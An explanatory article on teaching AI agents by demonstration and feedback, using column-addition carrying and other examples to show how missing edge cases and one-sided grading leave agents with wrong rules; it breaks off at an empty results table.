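# Why people teaching an AI by demonstration and feedback leave out edge cases, and what the AI then fails to learn

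## Teaching an AI by showing and by grading

A person can teach a computer program a new skill by demonstration and feedback, without writing code. The person performs the task while the program records the steps. The program then tries the task itself, and the person marks what it does as right or wrong. From these examples the program, usually an AI agent (software that takes actions, such as clicking and typing, on a user's behalf), works out a general rule for what to do next time. The quality of that rule depends heavily on the examples, which come from someone who may know the task very well but have little idea how the agent learns.

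Teaching by demonstration has reached ordinary office work. In July 2026 Anthropic released a feature called "Teach Claude a skill". Users record their screen while they complete a task and talk through it, and Claude reuses the workflow later (Sood, *Forget prompts*, 2026). *Work2Skill* (Liao, 2026) collects 350 recorded demonstrations of desktop work for the same purpose, screened for completeness and success. Liao describes the difficulty as separating the rules of the workflow from the details of the occasion. If every invoice in the recording has an order number, the recording doesn't show what to do with an invoice that has none.

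### A session, step by step

Suppose a schoolteacher who cannot program wants software that checks each step as pupils add two three-digit numbers in columns. Such software is called an intelligent tutoring system, and developers can spend 200 to 300 hours programming one hour of instruction. *AI2T* (Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger, 2024) describes an alternative in which the teacher tutors an agent, also called AI2T (pronounced "A.I. tutee"), much as one would tutor a child. The rules the agent learns are then used to check pupils' work. Carnegie Mellon University (2020), where the three researchers worked, described an earlier version as a "show-and-correct" process.

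The schoolteacher starts with a blank worksheet on the screen, types in a first problem, such as 528 + 316, and solves it step by step, writing a 4 under the 8 and the 6, then a small 1 above the next column, and so on. Each step is a *demonstration*, an example in which the teacher carries out the task, or one step of it, for the agent to learn from. For each demonstration, the agent searches combinations of simple arithmetic functions for a formula that gives the same result. It may find a few candidates or thousands. The 4 could be the ones digit of 8 + 6, but it could also be 3 + 1, since both of those digits are on the worksheet. The schoolteacher shows which formula is right by clicking on the 8 and the 6, or by describing the formula in words.

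After the schoolteacher works two or three problems by hand, the agent takes over the solving. The schoolteacher types in a new problem, the agent proposes next steps, and the schoolteacher answers Yes or No to each. This is *grading*, feedback in which the teacher marks something the agent did or proposed as right or wrong or, in some other systems, as better or worse. A typical AI2T session covers 10 to 20 problems, with about five minutes of demonstrating and 15 to 25 minutes of grading.

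In AI2T, the schoolteacher is meant to mark every step the agent proposes Yes or No, not only the first correct one. A pupil may write either the digit or the carried 1 first, and the finished tutoring program has to accept both and reject everything else. After the last mark, an on-screen prompt asks the teacher to demonstrate any correct step that is still missing. The prompt matters because the agent can also fail to propose a correct step, and the teacher can't mark a step that never appeared.

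A step that the teacher demonstrates or marks Yes becomes a *positive example*, a case where the action is right, and a step marked No becomes a *negative example*, a case where it is wrong. Once the agent gets most steps right, nearly every click is a Yes, so the training set shows *class imbalance*, meaning that one label greatly outnumbers the other. *STAND* (Weitekamp, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the part of AI2T that learns from these marks, describes small and heavily imbalanced data as normal for this work.

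The task doesn't specify when teaching is complete, so the schoolteacher stops when satisfied. In AI2T, a certainty score beside each of the agent's proposals helps the schoolteacher decide. To check whether the schoolteacher stopped too early, researchers test the agent on a *holdout set*, a set of cases kept out of training. AI2T's holdout set had 100 problems in each subject. This test exposes an agent that has merely memorised its lessons, but it exposes a wrong rule only if it includes cases where that rule and the right one give different answers.

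### Interactive task learning

Research on sessions like this one is called *interactive task learning*. It draws on older work from separate fields, including robotics, cognitive psychology and programming by demonstration. The Strüngmann Forum's *Interactive Task Learning*, the volume that did much to define the programme, came out of a meeting in Frankfurt in May 2017. The meeting's organisers felt that the split between disciplines had held the subject back.

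In *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*, Laird, Mohan and colleagues define learning broadly as an agent getting better at a task through interactions with its world and with other agents, including sensing, acting and communicating. They have in mind an agent that learns a whole task from scratch, in real time, from an instructor. Their agent, Rosie, learns puzzles, errands and simple kitchen jobs this way, and starts a new exchange with the instructor whenever it encounters a word it does not know.

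Wray, Taatgen and colleagues acknowledge in *Functional Knowledge Requirements for Interactive Task Learning* that the field's boundaries are disputed. They count only two-way exchanges as interaction, which rules out instructional videos. By that standard, a screen recording on its own falls outside the field, but a user's later corrections to the agent's interpretation of it fall within the field.

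Newer systems combine several kinds of teaching. In *InterPReT* (2026), laypeople teach an agent over several rounds with instructions and demonstrations. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) mentions numerical rewards, critiques and plain language as other kinds of feedback that people give to learning agents. The basic division is still between learning by observing human examples and refining what the agent knows through human feedback, a distinction made in *Stop replacing salt with sugar!* (2025), a paper about an agent that swaps ingredients in recipes.

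### Knowing how and knowing when

Laird and colleagues use baking to distinguish how to perform an action from when to perform it, either of which an agent may have to learn. The agent may already know how to break eggs and mix them with sugar but not know when to do either. The condition under which a learned rule or action should apply is its *precondition*.

People find actions easier to teach than preconditions. They can perform an action or put it into words. To state the precondition, they would have to foresee how the rule should apply in every odd case, and, as Weitekamp and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper, the information the software works from may be invisible to them or too complex to display. Grading is used because it only requires the teacher to recognise a wrong step, not to state the precondition.

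AI2T uses separate mechanisms to learn three parts of a skill: the formula (*how*), the boxes it reads from and writes to (*where*), and the precondition (*when*). According to Weitekamp and colleagues, AI2T typically learns *how* and *where* from one or two examples, but needs several more, some right and some wrong, to learn *when*.

Carrying in column addition divides along these lines. One demonstration is enough to show how to write a carried 1, which goes in the box above the next column to the left, but it leaves almost entirely open when to write one. Even in words, the condition is easy to get slightly wrong, including for people who have thought about carrying for years. The 2026 paper gives the correct condition, which is to carry if the column's total is 10 or greater. The 2024 paper, and before it Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger (2020), in *An Interaction Design for Machine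 Teaching to Develop AI Tutors*, refer in passing to totals greater than 10, which leaves out 10 itself. The slip is only in the prose, since the practice problems in the 2020 study treat 10 correctly.

### An agent that looks finished

Suppose the schoolteacher trains the agent on three sensible problems: 222 + 222, 777 + 777 and 543 + 678. The AI2T researchers used the first two to show newcomers how to use the tool, and the third comes from the 2020 study. No column carries in the first problem, and every column carries in the other two. After some early corrections, the agent gets every step right and the schoolteacher clicks Yes each time, so the agent appears fully trained.

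The AI may still have learned the wrong rule. Let *a* and *b* be the two printed digits in a column, and let *c* be 1 if the column to the right carried and 0 if it did not. The right rule is to carry when *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 10. A simpler rule ignores *c* and carries when *a* + *b* ≥ 10. The two rules agree in every column of all three problems. They differ only when *a* + *b* = 9 and *c* = 1, because the column then reaches ten only with the 1 carried into it.

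The tens columns of four problems show the difference:

| Problem | Printed digits in the tens column | Carried in | Total | Right rule | "Printed digits reach ten" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 222 + 222 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 4 | no carry | no carry |
| 543 + 678 | 4 and 7 | 1 | 12 | carry | carry |
| 452 + 345 | 5 and 4 | 0 | 9 | no carry | no carry |
| 457 + 345 | 5 and 4 | 1 | 10 | carry | **no carry** |

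When adding 457 + 345, the agent with the simpler rule writes the 2 and carries the 1 correctly, then writes 0 in the tens column but leaves the next carry box empty. It gets 702 instead of 802. In a tutoring program, the same rule would reject a pupil's correct 1 in that box.

In the last two rows, the tens column has the same printed digits, but a 1 is carried into it only in 457 + 345, so carrying from that column is right there and wrong in 452 + 345. A *near miss* is a negative example that differs from a positive one in a single relevant respect, or very few, and 452 + 345 is a near miss for carrying in the tens column. The schoolteacher needs both problems. With 457 + 345 alone, the agent could change its rule to "carry when the printed digits reach nine", which fits everything so far but fails on 452 + 345. The four rows are still not enough, because "carry whenever a 1 was carried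 in" fits all of them too. The ones column of 543 + 678 rules that out, because 3 and 8 make eleven and nothing was carried in.

Varied problems do not guarantee the contrast. A three-digit addition has eight possible carry patterns, because each of the three columns either carries or does not. A careful teacher could work through all eight with digits that add up to 4 or 14 and never produce a column that adds up to 9 with a 1 carried into it. A teacher who chooses problems at random might miss that column too. The 2020 study allowed for this with 11 set problems, the first eight covering one pattern each and the last three having carries that come out wrong if the solver forgets the carried 1. Weitekamp and colleagues also noted that many different sets of conditions will often separate the same right examples from the same wrong ones, so an agent that commits to a single set can easily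 choose a bad one.

### Boundary cases and rare cases

The nine-and-one column is an *edge case*, a situation that the learned behaviour must handle differently from the typical one. The term covers both *boundary cases*, which lie close to the line between where an action is right and where it is wrong, and *rare cases*, which seldom occur. The two often overlap, but a case can be one without being the other. The nine-and-one column is both, because its total only just reaches ten and most columns are not like it.

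Boundary cases and rare cases do not always overlap. If a firm requires a manager's signature on every expense claim of 50 euros or more, claims for 49 and 51 euros are boundary cases, but its clerks may see them all day. For an agent that has practised only on pairs of three-digit numbers, 57 + 345 is a rare case because one box in the hundreds column is empty. This difficulty is unrelated to whether the 3 in that column is close to ten, the point at which carrying begins.

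To check whether teachers leave out boundary cases, a researcher has to know the correct rule and see how close the examples come to its boundary on both sides. Counting how often each situation arises doesn't show this. Those counts are what the researcher needs for rare cases, which are a matter of *coverage*, or how far the training examples include the situations the agent will later meet. The remedies also differ. A teacher who knows where the boundary is can invent a good contrasting example in a minute, while fifty more typical problems may add nothing. But thinking carefully about the carrying rule won't bring a rare problem like 57 + 345 to mind. Somebody has to have seen or thought of such a problem, or else people have to keep collecting examples until one turns up.

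### Kinds of evidence

A mathematical proof can establish how many examples a learner needs under stated assumptions, but not what people actually provide. In simulations, a program replaces the human teacher. AI2T's simulated teacher grades every proposal and demonstrates every missing step, so careless grading cannot explain the agent's remaining errors. To show that an instruction or a screen layout changes which examples people choose, researchers need a laboratory experiment with random assignment, and the tasks in such experiments tend to be small and artificial. User studies test a real system, with less control. Weitekamp and colleagues ran two, changed several features between them and did not assign participants at random, and they say they cannot measure how much each change contributed. Robot studies include physical mishaps that don't occur with worksheets, but usually have few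 teachers. In interviews, teachers explain their choices, but the reasons they give may not be the ones they acted on. Records of systems in use come closest to everyday teaching and can show how often people correct an agent, but they don't capture errors that nobody noticed.

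## Theory: what a missing edge case costs the learner

After three addition problems, at least two carrying rules still fitted everything the agent had seen. These rules were in its *version space*, the set of rules a learner could hold that fit every example so far. Each new example eliminates the rules that get it wrong. If the remaining rules all give the same answer to an example, as those carrying rules do for 222 + 222, it eliminates none of them.

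*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) measures how many examples a good teacher needs. Each rule in a class has a smallest set of labelled examples that fits it and no other rule in the class. The *teaching dimension* of the class is the size of the largest of these sets, so that many well-chosen examples are enough to single out any rule in the class. The examples must work for every learner that chooses a rule fitting the data. Otherwise, teacher and learner could agree on a code in which the choice of examples identifies the rule.

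### A single dividing line

Suppose a firm wants a manager's signature on expense claims of 50 euros or more, and the agent knows that there is a cut-off in whole euros but not where it is. The examples "49 euros, no signature" and "50 euros, signature" are enough to identify it. A single example is enough only when the cut-off is at the very end of the scale, as Liu and Zhu (2015) show in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* with the whole numbers from 1 to 10. The teaching dimension is therefore two, whether claims run to a hundred euros or a million.

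Without such a teacher, the learner has to find the line from random examples. If the cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the learner may get at most a fraction ε of them wrong, it needs on the order of 1/ε examples. Only the nearest example on each side of the line matters, and with *n* examples the gap between those two shrinks roughly as 1/*n*.

In *active learning*, the learner chooses which case the teacher labels next. It can ask about the midpoint of the range still in doubt, and each answer halves that range, so about log₂(1/ε) answers are enough for an error of ε. For an error of one in a thousand, the learner needs on the order of a thousand random examples, ten questions, or two examples chosen by the teacher. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* gives the first two rates and also shows how quickly the advantage of asking questions can disappear.

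*The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training* (Suh, Zhu and Amershi, 2016) compares how many examples a car buyer needs to teach a robot assistant which prices are acceptable with how many questions an active learner, which chooses its own questions, needs to ask. In one task, prices run from $10,000 to $30,000 and the buyer will pay up to $19,000. The buyer can teach this limit with two examples, $19,000 as acceptable and $19,001 as unacceptable, while the active learner needs 14 questions. In the other task, prices run from $500 to $1,500 and the buyer wants a car costing between $1,260 and $1,360. The buyer can teach this range with four examples, one just inside and one just outside each end, while the active learner needs 26 questions.

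The four examples are an instance of a more general result. Goldman and Kearns prove that the teacher needs 2 + 2*d* examples for a box-shaped rule on *d* measurements. Two positive examples at opposite corners show that the box is at least that large, and one negative example just beyond each face shows that it is no larger. Each face needs its own negative example because no single one can set the limit for two faces.

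Under these assumptions, a teacher who chooses the best examples never needs more of them than an active learner needs questions. A successful active learner's questions and their answers already single out the rule, so the smallest set of examples that does so can't be larger. However, Goldman and Kearns show that finding this smallest set is in general as hard as the minimum set cover problem, which has no known fast exact method. A teacher can therefore know a rule perfectly and still not know which examples would teach it best.

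### Several conditions at once

Many preconditions require several things at once. Such a rule is called a *conjunction*. *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) used cartoon faces with 16 features, each with two possible forms. A face is angry if the outer ends of the brows are raised and the mouth turns down. The other 14 features are irrelevant, but the learner isn't told that. A rule can require a feature in one form, require it in the other, or ignore it, so the learner starts with 3¹⁶ possible rules, about 43 million.

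With *n* features, of which *r* are relevant, the number of examples needed is min(*n* + 1, *r* + 2). For the angry face that is four:

| Example | Mark | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| An angry face | Yes | 65,536 |
| An angry face with all 14 irrelevant features reversed | Yes | 4 |
| The second face with the brows changed | No | 2 |
| The second face with the mouth changed | No | 1 |

After the first face, each feature is either irrelevant or required in the form shown, which leaves 2¹⁶ possible rules. The second face eliminates every rule that requires any of the 14 irrelevant features. Four rules remain, which require nothing, only the brows, only the mouth, or both. More angry faces can't rule out any of them, because all four rules accept every angry face.

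When examples have 16 features, a rule that depends on eight of them takes ten examples to teach, two positive and eight near misses. The two positive examples leave 256 possible rules, and each near miss halves the number remaining. If all 16 features matter, a second positive example would have no irrelevant features to reverse, so one is enough and the total is 17, or *n* + 1 for *n* features.

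One face with several things wrong cannot replace several near misses. A face with the wrong brows and the wrong mouth fits "only the brows matter" just as well as "only the mouth matters". Goldman and Kearns turn this into a proof. Suppose *r* features are relevant and the teacher gives only *r* − 1 negative examples. For each negative example, pick one relevant feature that is wrong in it, and write a rule that requires only the picked features. This rule rejects all the negative examples and accepts all the positive ones, but it has at most *r* − 1 conditions, so it leaves out at least one relevant feature.

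The effect of a missing near miss depends on the length of the rule. If someone teaching the angry-face rule forgets the near miss for the brows, the agent may accept any face with a downturned mouth. It is then wrong about one face in four, and the teacher will probably notice. If someone teaching the eight-feature rule forgets one near miss, the agent may drop that condition and be wrong about only one face in 256, so it looks almost perfect on randomly drawn faces. But it accepts 512 of the 65,536 possible faces, and half of those are mistakes. For an agent that approves payments, the share of approvals that are mistakes matters more than the overall error rate.

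Random examples are an inefficient substitute for well-chosen ones. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, compare the two for conjunctions over six features. At most seven well-chosen examples are needed to teach any such rule exactly. The standard bound for random examples is 96, and even that guarantees only a 95% chance of an error rate no higher than 10%. If the rule has four conditions, only one case in 16 satisfies it, so an agent that always answered No would be within the 10%.

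A near miss also has to hold the irrelevant features constant, which is easy with cartoon faces and hard with real invoices. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, analyses a teacher who controls only the one relevant feature and lets the rest vary at random. Two examples that are close together on that feature will then differ on many others, and the learner may well base its rule on one of those. The more irrelevant features there are, the further apart the first two examples should be on the relevant one, and with very many they should be the two extremes. Later examples should move towards the boundary. So a teacher who begins with clear, typical cases may be doing the right thing, but does harm by stopping there. If the teacher can match the irrelevant features exactly, two examples at the boundary are enough again.

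A learner gains more from a near miss if it knows how the teacher picked it. In *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025), the learner asks about a case and receives the answer along with the closest case that has the opposite answer. It can then learn a threshold with one question instead of log(1/ε), and a box with two, however many measurements the box involves. If the learner knows only that the second case lies within some chosen distance of the first, and not that it is the closest, learning a threshold again takes on the order of log(1/ε) questions.

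### Who chooses the examples

So far the teacher has been either perfect or absent. Suh and colleagues also analyse the people in between. Their *optimal* teacher gives a smallest possible teaching set and nothing else. A *seed* teacher falls short of that but gives at least one positive example from each separate region where the answer is yes. Everyone else is a *naive* teacher, who still labels every case correctly but may choose useless ones. For the car buyer with the $1,260 to $1,360 range, their worst-case formulas give these numbers of examples:

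| Who chooses the examples | Optimal teacher | Seed teacher | Naive teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 4 | no limit | no limit |
| The program | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| The person first, then the program | 4 | 16 | 30 |

"No limit" is literal. Suppose the buyer with the $19,000 ceiling tells the robot that $19,000 is acceptable, then $14,500, then $12,250, each time halving the gap to the price of the cheapest car. Every label is correct, but even a million such examples wouldn't rule out that the buyer will pay $30,000. The entry also covers a teacher who stops because they wrongly think the lesson is complete, as many people did in the experiment that accompanies the analysis.

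In the mixed arrangement, the person may choose as many examples as the teaching dimension, four in this case, and then the program asks questions until only one rule is left. If all four examples are useless, the total is 4 + 26 = 30. Since the teaching dimension is never larger than the number of questions active learning needs, a bad teacher can at most double the number needed by active learning alone. This limit holds only if the program can choose which cases to ask about. In the addition session, the schoolteacher types in every problem, so the agent cannot request 457 + 345.

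The seed teacher's 16 comes from the way an active learner has to search for an interval. Not knowing where the acceptable prices are, it tries the midpoint of the range, then the quarters, then the eighths. For the car buyer, that means $1,000, then $750 and $1,250, then $625, $875, $1,125 and $1,375. Of these, $1,250 is ten dollars too low and $1,375 is fifteen dollars too high. The learner doesn't find an acceptable price until its 14th question, at about $1,312, and it uses the other 12 questions to find the two ends of the interval. If the buyer had given it any one acceptable price, it would not have needed the first 14.

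Suh and colleagues call this phase blind search, and it gets longer as the region shrinks. An interval that takes up a fraction *w* of the range can need up to 2/*w* questions. Dasgupta explains why no cleverer method avoids the problem. If the line is cut into 1/ε slices and the right answer is yes in exactly one of them, a no in one slice rules out only that slice. The learner then has to try about half the slices to have an even chance of finding the right one, and active learning is no better than random sampling.

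A person can often spare the learner the search by supplying an example. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016), in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, give the example of a hate-speech filter. A random batch of text may contain no hate speech, but anyone with a search engine can find some in a minute. If the yes cases form a single interval, one positive example cuts the number of questions from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error. For an error of one in a thousand, that means about twenty questions instead of roughly a thousand. If the yes cases form several separate regions, the learner needs an example from each. In the paper's algorithm, the person looks for a case that every remaining rule gets wrong, and the program goes back to asking questions once it has one.

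A few examples can teach a known exception, but examples are a very poor way to show that there are no others. Suppose a task has 1,000 possible cases, and the agent should act in all of them or in all but one. By an argument of Goldman and Kearns, a teacher who knows of an exception can teach the whole rule by showing that one case, but a teacher who knows that there is no exception has to show all 1,000, because any case left out might be the exception.

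### How often random examples miss a rare case

If a case occurs with frequency *p* and the examples are independent random draws, the chance that none of *n* examples includes it is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The nine-and-one column from the addition problems is uncommon when the digits are random. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 10 add up to 9 in the tens column and 45 produce a carry in the ones column. The tens column therefore reaches ten only because of the carry in 0.10 × 0.45 = 4.5% of problems. Eleven random problems, as many as the 2020 study set, would leave out this case with probability 0.955¹¹, or about 60%. In a typical AI2T session, that probability would be 63% with 10 problems and 40% with 20. The schoolteacher would need 66 random problems to have a 95% chance of seeing the case at least once.

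An agent that applies one carrying rule to every column can also learn it from the hundreds column, which lowers the 60% to about 36%, still high for a rule that children learn in primary school.

Even a random sample large enough to contain a rare case once on average will often miss it. If a case occurs once in a hundred times, a hundred random examples will include no instance of it 37% of the time. With ten different exceptions of that frequency, the agent will on average never see three or four of them. The same applies to testing. A holdout set of 100 random addition problems would almost certainly include the nine-and-one column, but it would miss a one-in-a-thousand case nine times out of ten, and an agent that gets that case wrong could then pass the test. In tasks with many steps, the frequency alone can understate the harm, since one mistake may lead the agent into further situations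 that nobody demonstrated.

These figures are a baseline that assumes teachers choose examples at random, which they don't. A teacher who remembers getting 457 + 345 wrong will show it first, and then the 60% is far too pessimistic. A teacher who likes tidy problems such as 222 + 222 may never show it, and then *p* is effectively zero and more examples don't help. Real examples also come in clusters, so fifty invoices from one quiet afternoon are not fifty independent draws from the year's invoices. The baseline is useful mainly for comparison. If people's examples include the rare case less often than random ones would, the shortage comes from how people choose, not from bad luck.

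### Where the assumptions fail

The exact counts above all assume that the learner starts with the right kind of rule. The robot assistant was limited to rules with a single ceiling. If rules with gaps had also been possible, $19,000 and $19,001 would not have settled whether $15,000 was acceptable. Goldman and Kearns find the same problem with rules of the form "A or B or C". Examples can force the learner to add an alternative, but no example can rule out one more, so somebody has to specify the maximum number. Office procedures are full of such lists. For most modern agents, nobody can write down the class of possible rules, let alone compute its teaching dimension. But it is probably still true for them that examples on which the rival rules agree can't decide between those rules.

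The counts also assume correct labels. A single wrong label permanently rules out the correct rule, and Suh and colleagues found wrong labels in 3.5% of cases on a task as simple as the car prices. Beygelzimer and colleagues consider it reasonable to trust a counterexample that a person has chosen, because people will tend to choose clear-cut ones. Clear-cut counterexamples help find a region the agent has missed, but they are less useful for placing a boundary exactly, because the informative cases there are the ones people may hesitate over.

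The third assumption, that the learner keeps every rule that fits the examples, matters most for what a teacher would see. As Liu and Zhu point out, modern learners usually settle on one rule. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, puts its line midway between the nearest examples on either side. A teacher who knows this can skip the boundary cases, because labeling $10,000 acceptable and $28,000 unacceptable puts the line at exactly $19,000. If the teacher doesn't know this and uses $18,000 and $30,000 instead, the robot will pay up to almost $24,000.

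Cakmak and Thomaz's face-learning program keeps every rule that fits the examples so far and answers "Not sure" when those rules disagree. If the teacher has left out the near miss for the brows, the program answers "Not sure" when tested on a face with a downturned mouth and the wrong brows, so the teacher can see that something is missing. An agent that has settled on one rule gives a definite answer for the same face, and the teacher discovers the gap only by testing that face and noticing that the answer is wrong.

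## Theory and simulation: how grading an agent's own attempts skews the examples

The calculations so far assumed that somebody chose the examples well or drew them at random, but neither is true once grading begins. The schoolteacher still types in each problem, while the agent's current rule determines which steps the schoolteacher marks. The agent then refits its rule to all the marks so far, and the new rule produces the next proposals. The schoolteacher never sees a step that the current rule rejects, so the examples depend on the rule they are supposed to correct.

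### What the teacher gets to mark

Whenever the agent could carry a 1, it either does so or holds back, and either choice may be right or wrong:

| Outcome | In column addition | Mark the teacher can give |
|---|---|---|
| Acts rightly | Carries from a column that totals 12 | Yes |
| Acts wrongly | Carries from a column that totals 9 | No |
| Wrongly holds back | Doesn't carry from a column that totals 10 | None |
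| Rightly holds back | Doesn't carry from a column that totals 4 | None |

An agent that carries only when a column's printed digits add up to at least ten misses the carry from the tens column in 457 + 345, where the 1 carried from the ones column brings 5 + 4 to ten. Because the agent proposes no carry there, the schoolteacher has nothing to mark. An agent that carries whenever the printed digits add up to at least nine proposes a surplus 1 in 452 + 345, and the schoolteacher clicks No.

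Grading can therefore narrow a rule that is too broad, but it can't widen one that is too narrow. With the eight-condition rule for cartoon faces, for example, if the agent has missed one condition, half the faces it accepts are mistakes. The teacher will probably see one within the first few proposals, and each is an ideal near miss. If the agent instead has all eight conditions and a ninth that doesn't belong, it accepts only 128 of the 256 right faces, and no wrong ones. The teacher can approve every proposal without discovering that the agent leaves out the other 128.

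When one step of a task depends on another, an omission may show up later. If the agent leaves out the carry in 457 + 345, it adds 4 and 3 in the hundreds column and proposes a 7, which the schoolteacher will mark No. The No rules out the 7, but a demonstration still has to supply the missing 1. Other omissions don't show up in a later step. If an expense agent asks a manager to sign a 45-euro claim, the manager can object that claims under 50 euros don't need a signature. But if it pays a 55-euro claim without asking, nobody receives a request to object to. Preference ratings for language models have a similar limit, since people can only compare answers that a model has produced.

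### Apple tasting

Theorists call this kind of feedback *apple tasting*. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, studied a learner that accepts or rejects one case after another and gets feedback only when it accepts. Someone sorting apples can find out whether an apple is rotten by biting into it, but learns nothing about the apples they throw away. Tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one both count as mistakes.

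Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, use two rules to show the asymmetry. Under one, an action is right in a single case and wrong in all others, and the other reverses this. To illustrate the first rule, suppose exactly one of a firm's many suppliers needs a customs form with each invoice, and the agent has to learn which. If somebody told it the right answer after every invoice, it could attach no forms until the first correction and would make only one mistake. If it gets feedback only on the forms it attaches, it has to attach some at random to find out which supplier needs them.

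Over 10,000 invoices, an agent that tries this on one invoice in a hundred will attach about 100 forms wrongly. In the worst case, it will also send out about 100 of the right supplier's invoices without a form before it happens to attach one. That makes about 200 mistakes. Trying twice as often would produce about 200 wrong forms and 50 missing ones, and trying half as often would reverse those numbers, so either change raises the total to 250. The general bound that Helmbold and colleagues proved gives the same 200. It is

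*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋),

where *T* is the number of cases, and *M*₊ and *M*₋ are the most wrong acceptances and wrong rejections the learner would make with full feedback, here 0 and 1.

If every supplier except one needs the form, the agent can attach it to everything. It will be marked wrong the first time the exception arises, after making only one mistake. One-sided feedback therefore works well for a skill that nearly always applies, but badly for one that seldom does, such as escalating a complaint or refusing a payment. Raman and colleagues show that the worst-case number of mistakes grows with the square root of *T* only under this kind of feedback. When the learner is told every answer, that number either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to *T*.

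Choosing which case to try next does not always let a learner escape the problem. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) analyse a learner with that freedom, much like a company that reads all the applications for a job before deciding whom to interview. They find that as the number of cases increases, the number of mistakes either stays constant, grows at most logarithmically, grows roughly as the square root of the number of cases, or grows in proportion to the number of cases. By their classification, mistakes on the rule with a single right case still grow roughly as the square root. The learner still has to try cases that will probably turn out wrong, whatever order it takes them in.

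Practical systems have the same problem. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) gives the example of a spam filter whose users never open the spam folder, so nobody corrects it when it hides a genuine message. One-sided feedback can severely impair older learning methods that change their rule only after a mistake. The standard apple-tasting remedy helped, but it used more labels than necessary, and two active learning methods did better in the paper's experiments.

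All these remedies require the learner to accept some cases it has doubts about. In a tutoring session, the teacher can grade a doubtful proposal with one click, but an agent that makes doubtful payments to see what happens would be harder to defend. Most of the general methods also explored at random, which a teacher might mistake for a fault. Chase and Mehalel's *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gave the first widely applicable method without random choices. AI2T relies on the teacher to demonstrate any steps it has left out, rather than deliberately proposing steps it considers wrong. Such demonstrations aren't part of pure apple tasting, and they help only if the teacher notices the omission.

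### Fewer mistakes, fewer corrections

Even the proposals that do appear yield fewer and fewer corrections. Suppose the agent's first proposal has a 50% chance of being wrong and each grading lowers that chance by a tenth, to 45%, then 40.5%, and so on. The expected number of Nos in 100 gradings is

0.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰) / 0.1 ≈ 5.

More than three of the five expected Nos come in the first ten gradings. The last 50 gradings add only about 0.03, and the expected total would still be five if the teacher kept grading forever. An agent that learns more slowly collects more negative examples. If its chance of a mistake fell by only a hundredth of its value each time, 100 gradings would yield about 32 Nos.

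These numbers are invented, and real error rates don't fall so smoothly. An agent that is wrong only about a rare case keeps making mistakes as often as that case occurs. The teacher sees a long run of correct steps and may well stop before the case comes up.

In the STAND paper, Weitekamp and colleagues say that negative examples from interactive teaching are infrequent, become rarer over time and differ from one another, because a system tends not to make similar mistakes twice. They offer this as a general observation and give no counts from sessions with people, but it agrees with the arithmetic. The dissimilarity may matter as much as the scarcity, because if the five Nos come from five different kinds of mistake, each is the only evidence for its exception.

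Many standard methods are designed to give little weight to a lone example, because in a large and noisy dataset it is often an error. A random forest, for instance, trains many decision trees, each on a random resample of the data, and has them vote. With 100 examples, about 37% of the votes come from trees trained without a given lone exception.

The usual treatment for class imbalance is *reweighting*. With 95 Yeses and 5 Nos, each No can count 19 times, so that the two sides balance. This helps when a learner would otherwise get a few Nos wrong to fit the Yeses better, but it cannot supply a case that never arose. A rule's weighted error is the sum of the weights of the examples it gets wrong, so a rule that gets none wrong has an error of zero whatever the weights are. After 222 + 222, 777 + 777 and 543 + 678, both carrying rules have an error of zero, and no choice of weights can separate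 them. Adding 457 + 345 with a weight of one would separate them.

Reweighting may still change which of the two rules the agent picks, because many learners choose among equally good rules by counting examples. But nothing in the examples makes the new choice more likely to be right. Reweighting also gives a mistaken "No" 19 times the influence. The same limit applies when robotics researchers give extra weight to people's corrections.

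### Keeping every candidate rule

If several rules still fit the examples after grading, the learner can at least avoid picking one arbitrarily. A decision tree learns by repeatedly finding the yes-or-no fact that best separates the Yes examples from the No examples. When several facts tie, it picks one, often at random. In the three addition problems, "the printed digits reach ten" and "the total reaches ten" separate the examples equally well, so the tree's choice of carrying rule is arbitrary.

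STAND branches on every fact that ties, or nearly ties, for best, and repeats this within each resulting group until every group contains only Yeses or only Nos. The number of branches would normally grow too fast, but STAND stores groups with the same examples only once, even when several routes lead to them. This produces a compact record of all the rules the tree could have reached by breaking ties differently. The record approximates a version space, with the advantage that one wrong mark from the teacher doesn't eliminate every rule. In timing tests on an ordinary laptop, refitting STAND took 5.3 milliseconds on average, compared with 4.4 for a single decision tree.

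STAND also uses this record to calculate a certainty score. In the 2024 version of the paper, for each group of Yes examples, STAND lists the alternative conditions that pick out the group and the other facts its members share. To score a new step, it finds the groups that accept the step, calculates the fraction of each list that would remain if the teacher marked the step Yes, and averages those fractions. A step that agrees with 15 of the 20 items on a single list scores 75%. STAND does the same for the No groups and uses the higher of the two averages, with a minus sign if it came from the No groups. If the two carrying rules were the only items listed, carrying in the nine-and-one column would score 50%, which clearly suggests that the agent needs more examples there.

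At 100%, a Yes from the teacher would change nothing, and AI2T uses this score to suggest to users that training is complete. However, according to the 2024 version, a score of 100% may be false if the examples are very similar or include few negatives. The score is therefore least dependable in the sessions where teachers most need it, because grading an agent's own attempts produces few negatives and people who like tidy problems supply similar examples.

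### STAND on synthetic and ordinary data

For the published version in 2026, Weitekamp and colleagues built a synthetic test to resemble precondition learning. It has 400 features and only 100 training examples, 20 of them negative. They also ran STAND with *shrinkage*, a smoothing step that pulls the prediction from a small group of examples towards those of the larger groups it came from. An appendix tests the same learners on six ordinary datasets, including medical records, congressional votes and soybean diseases:

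| Learner | Accuracy, synthetic test | Average accuracy, ordinary datasets |
|---|---|---|
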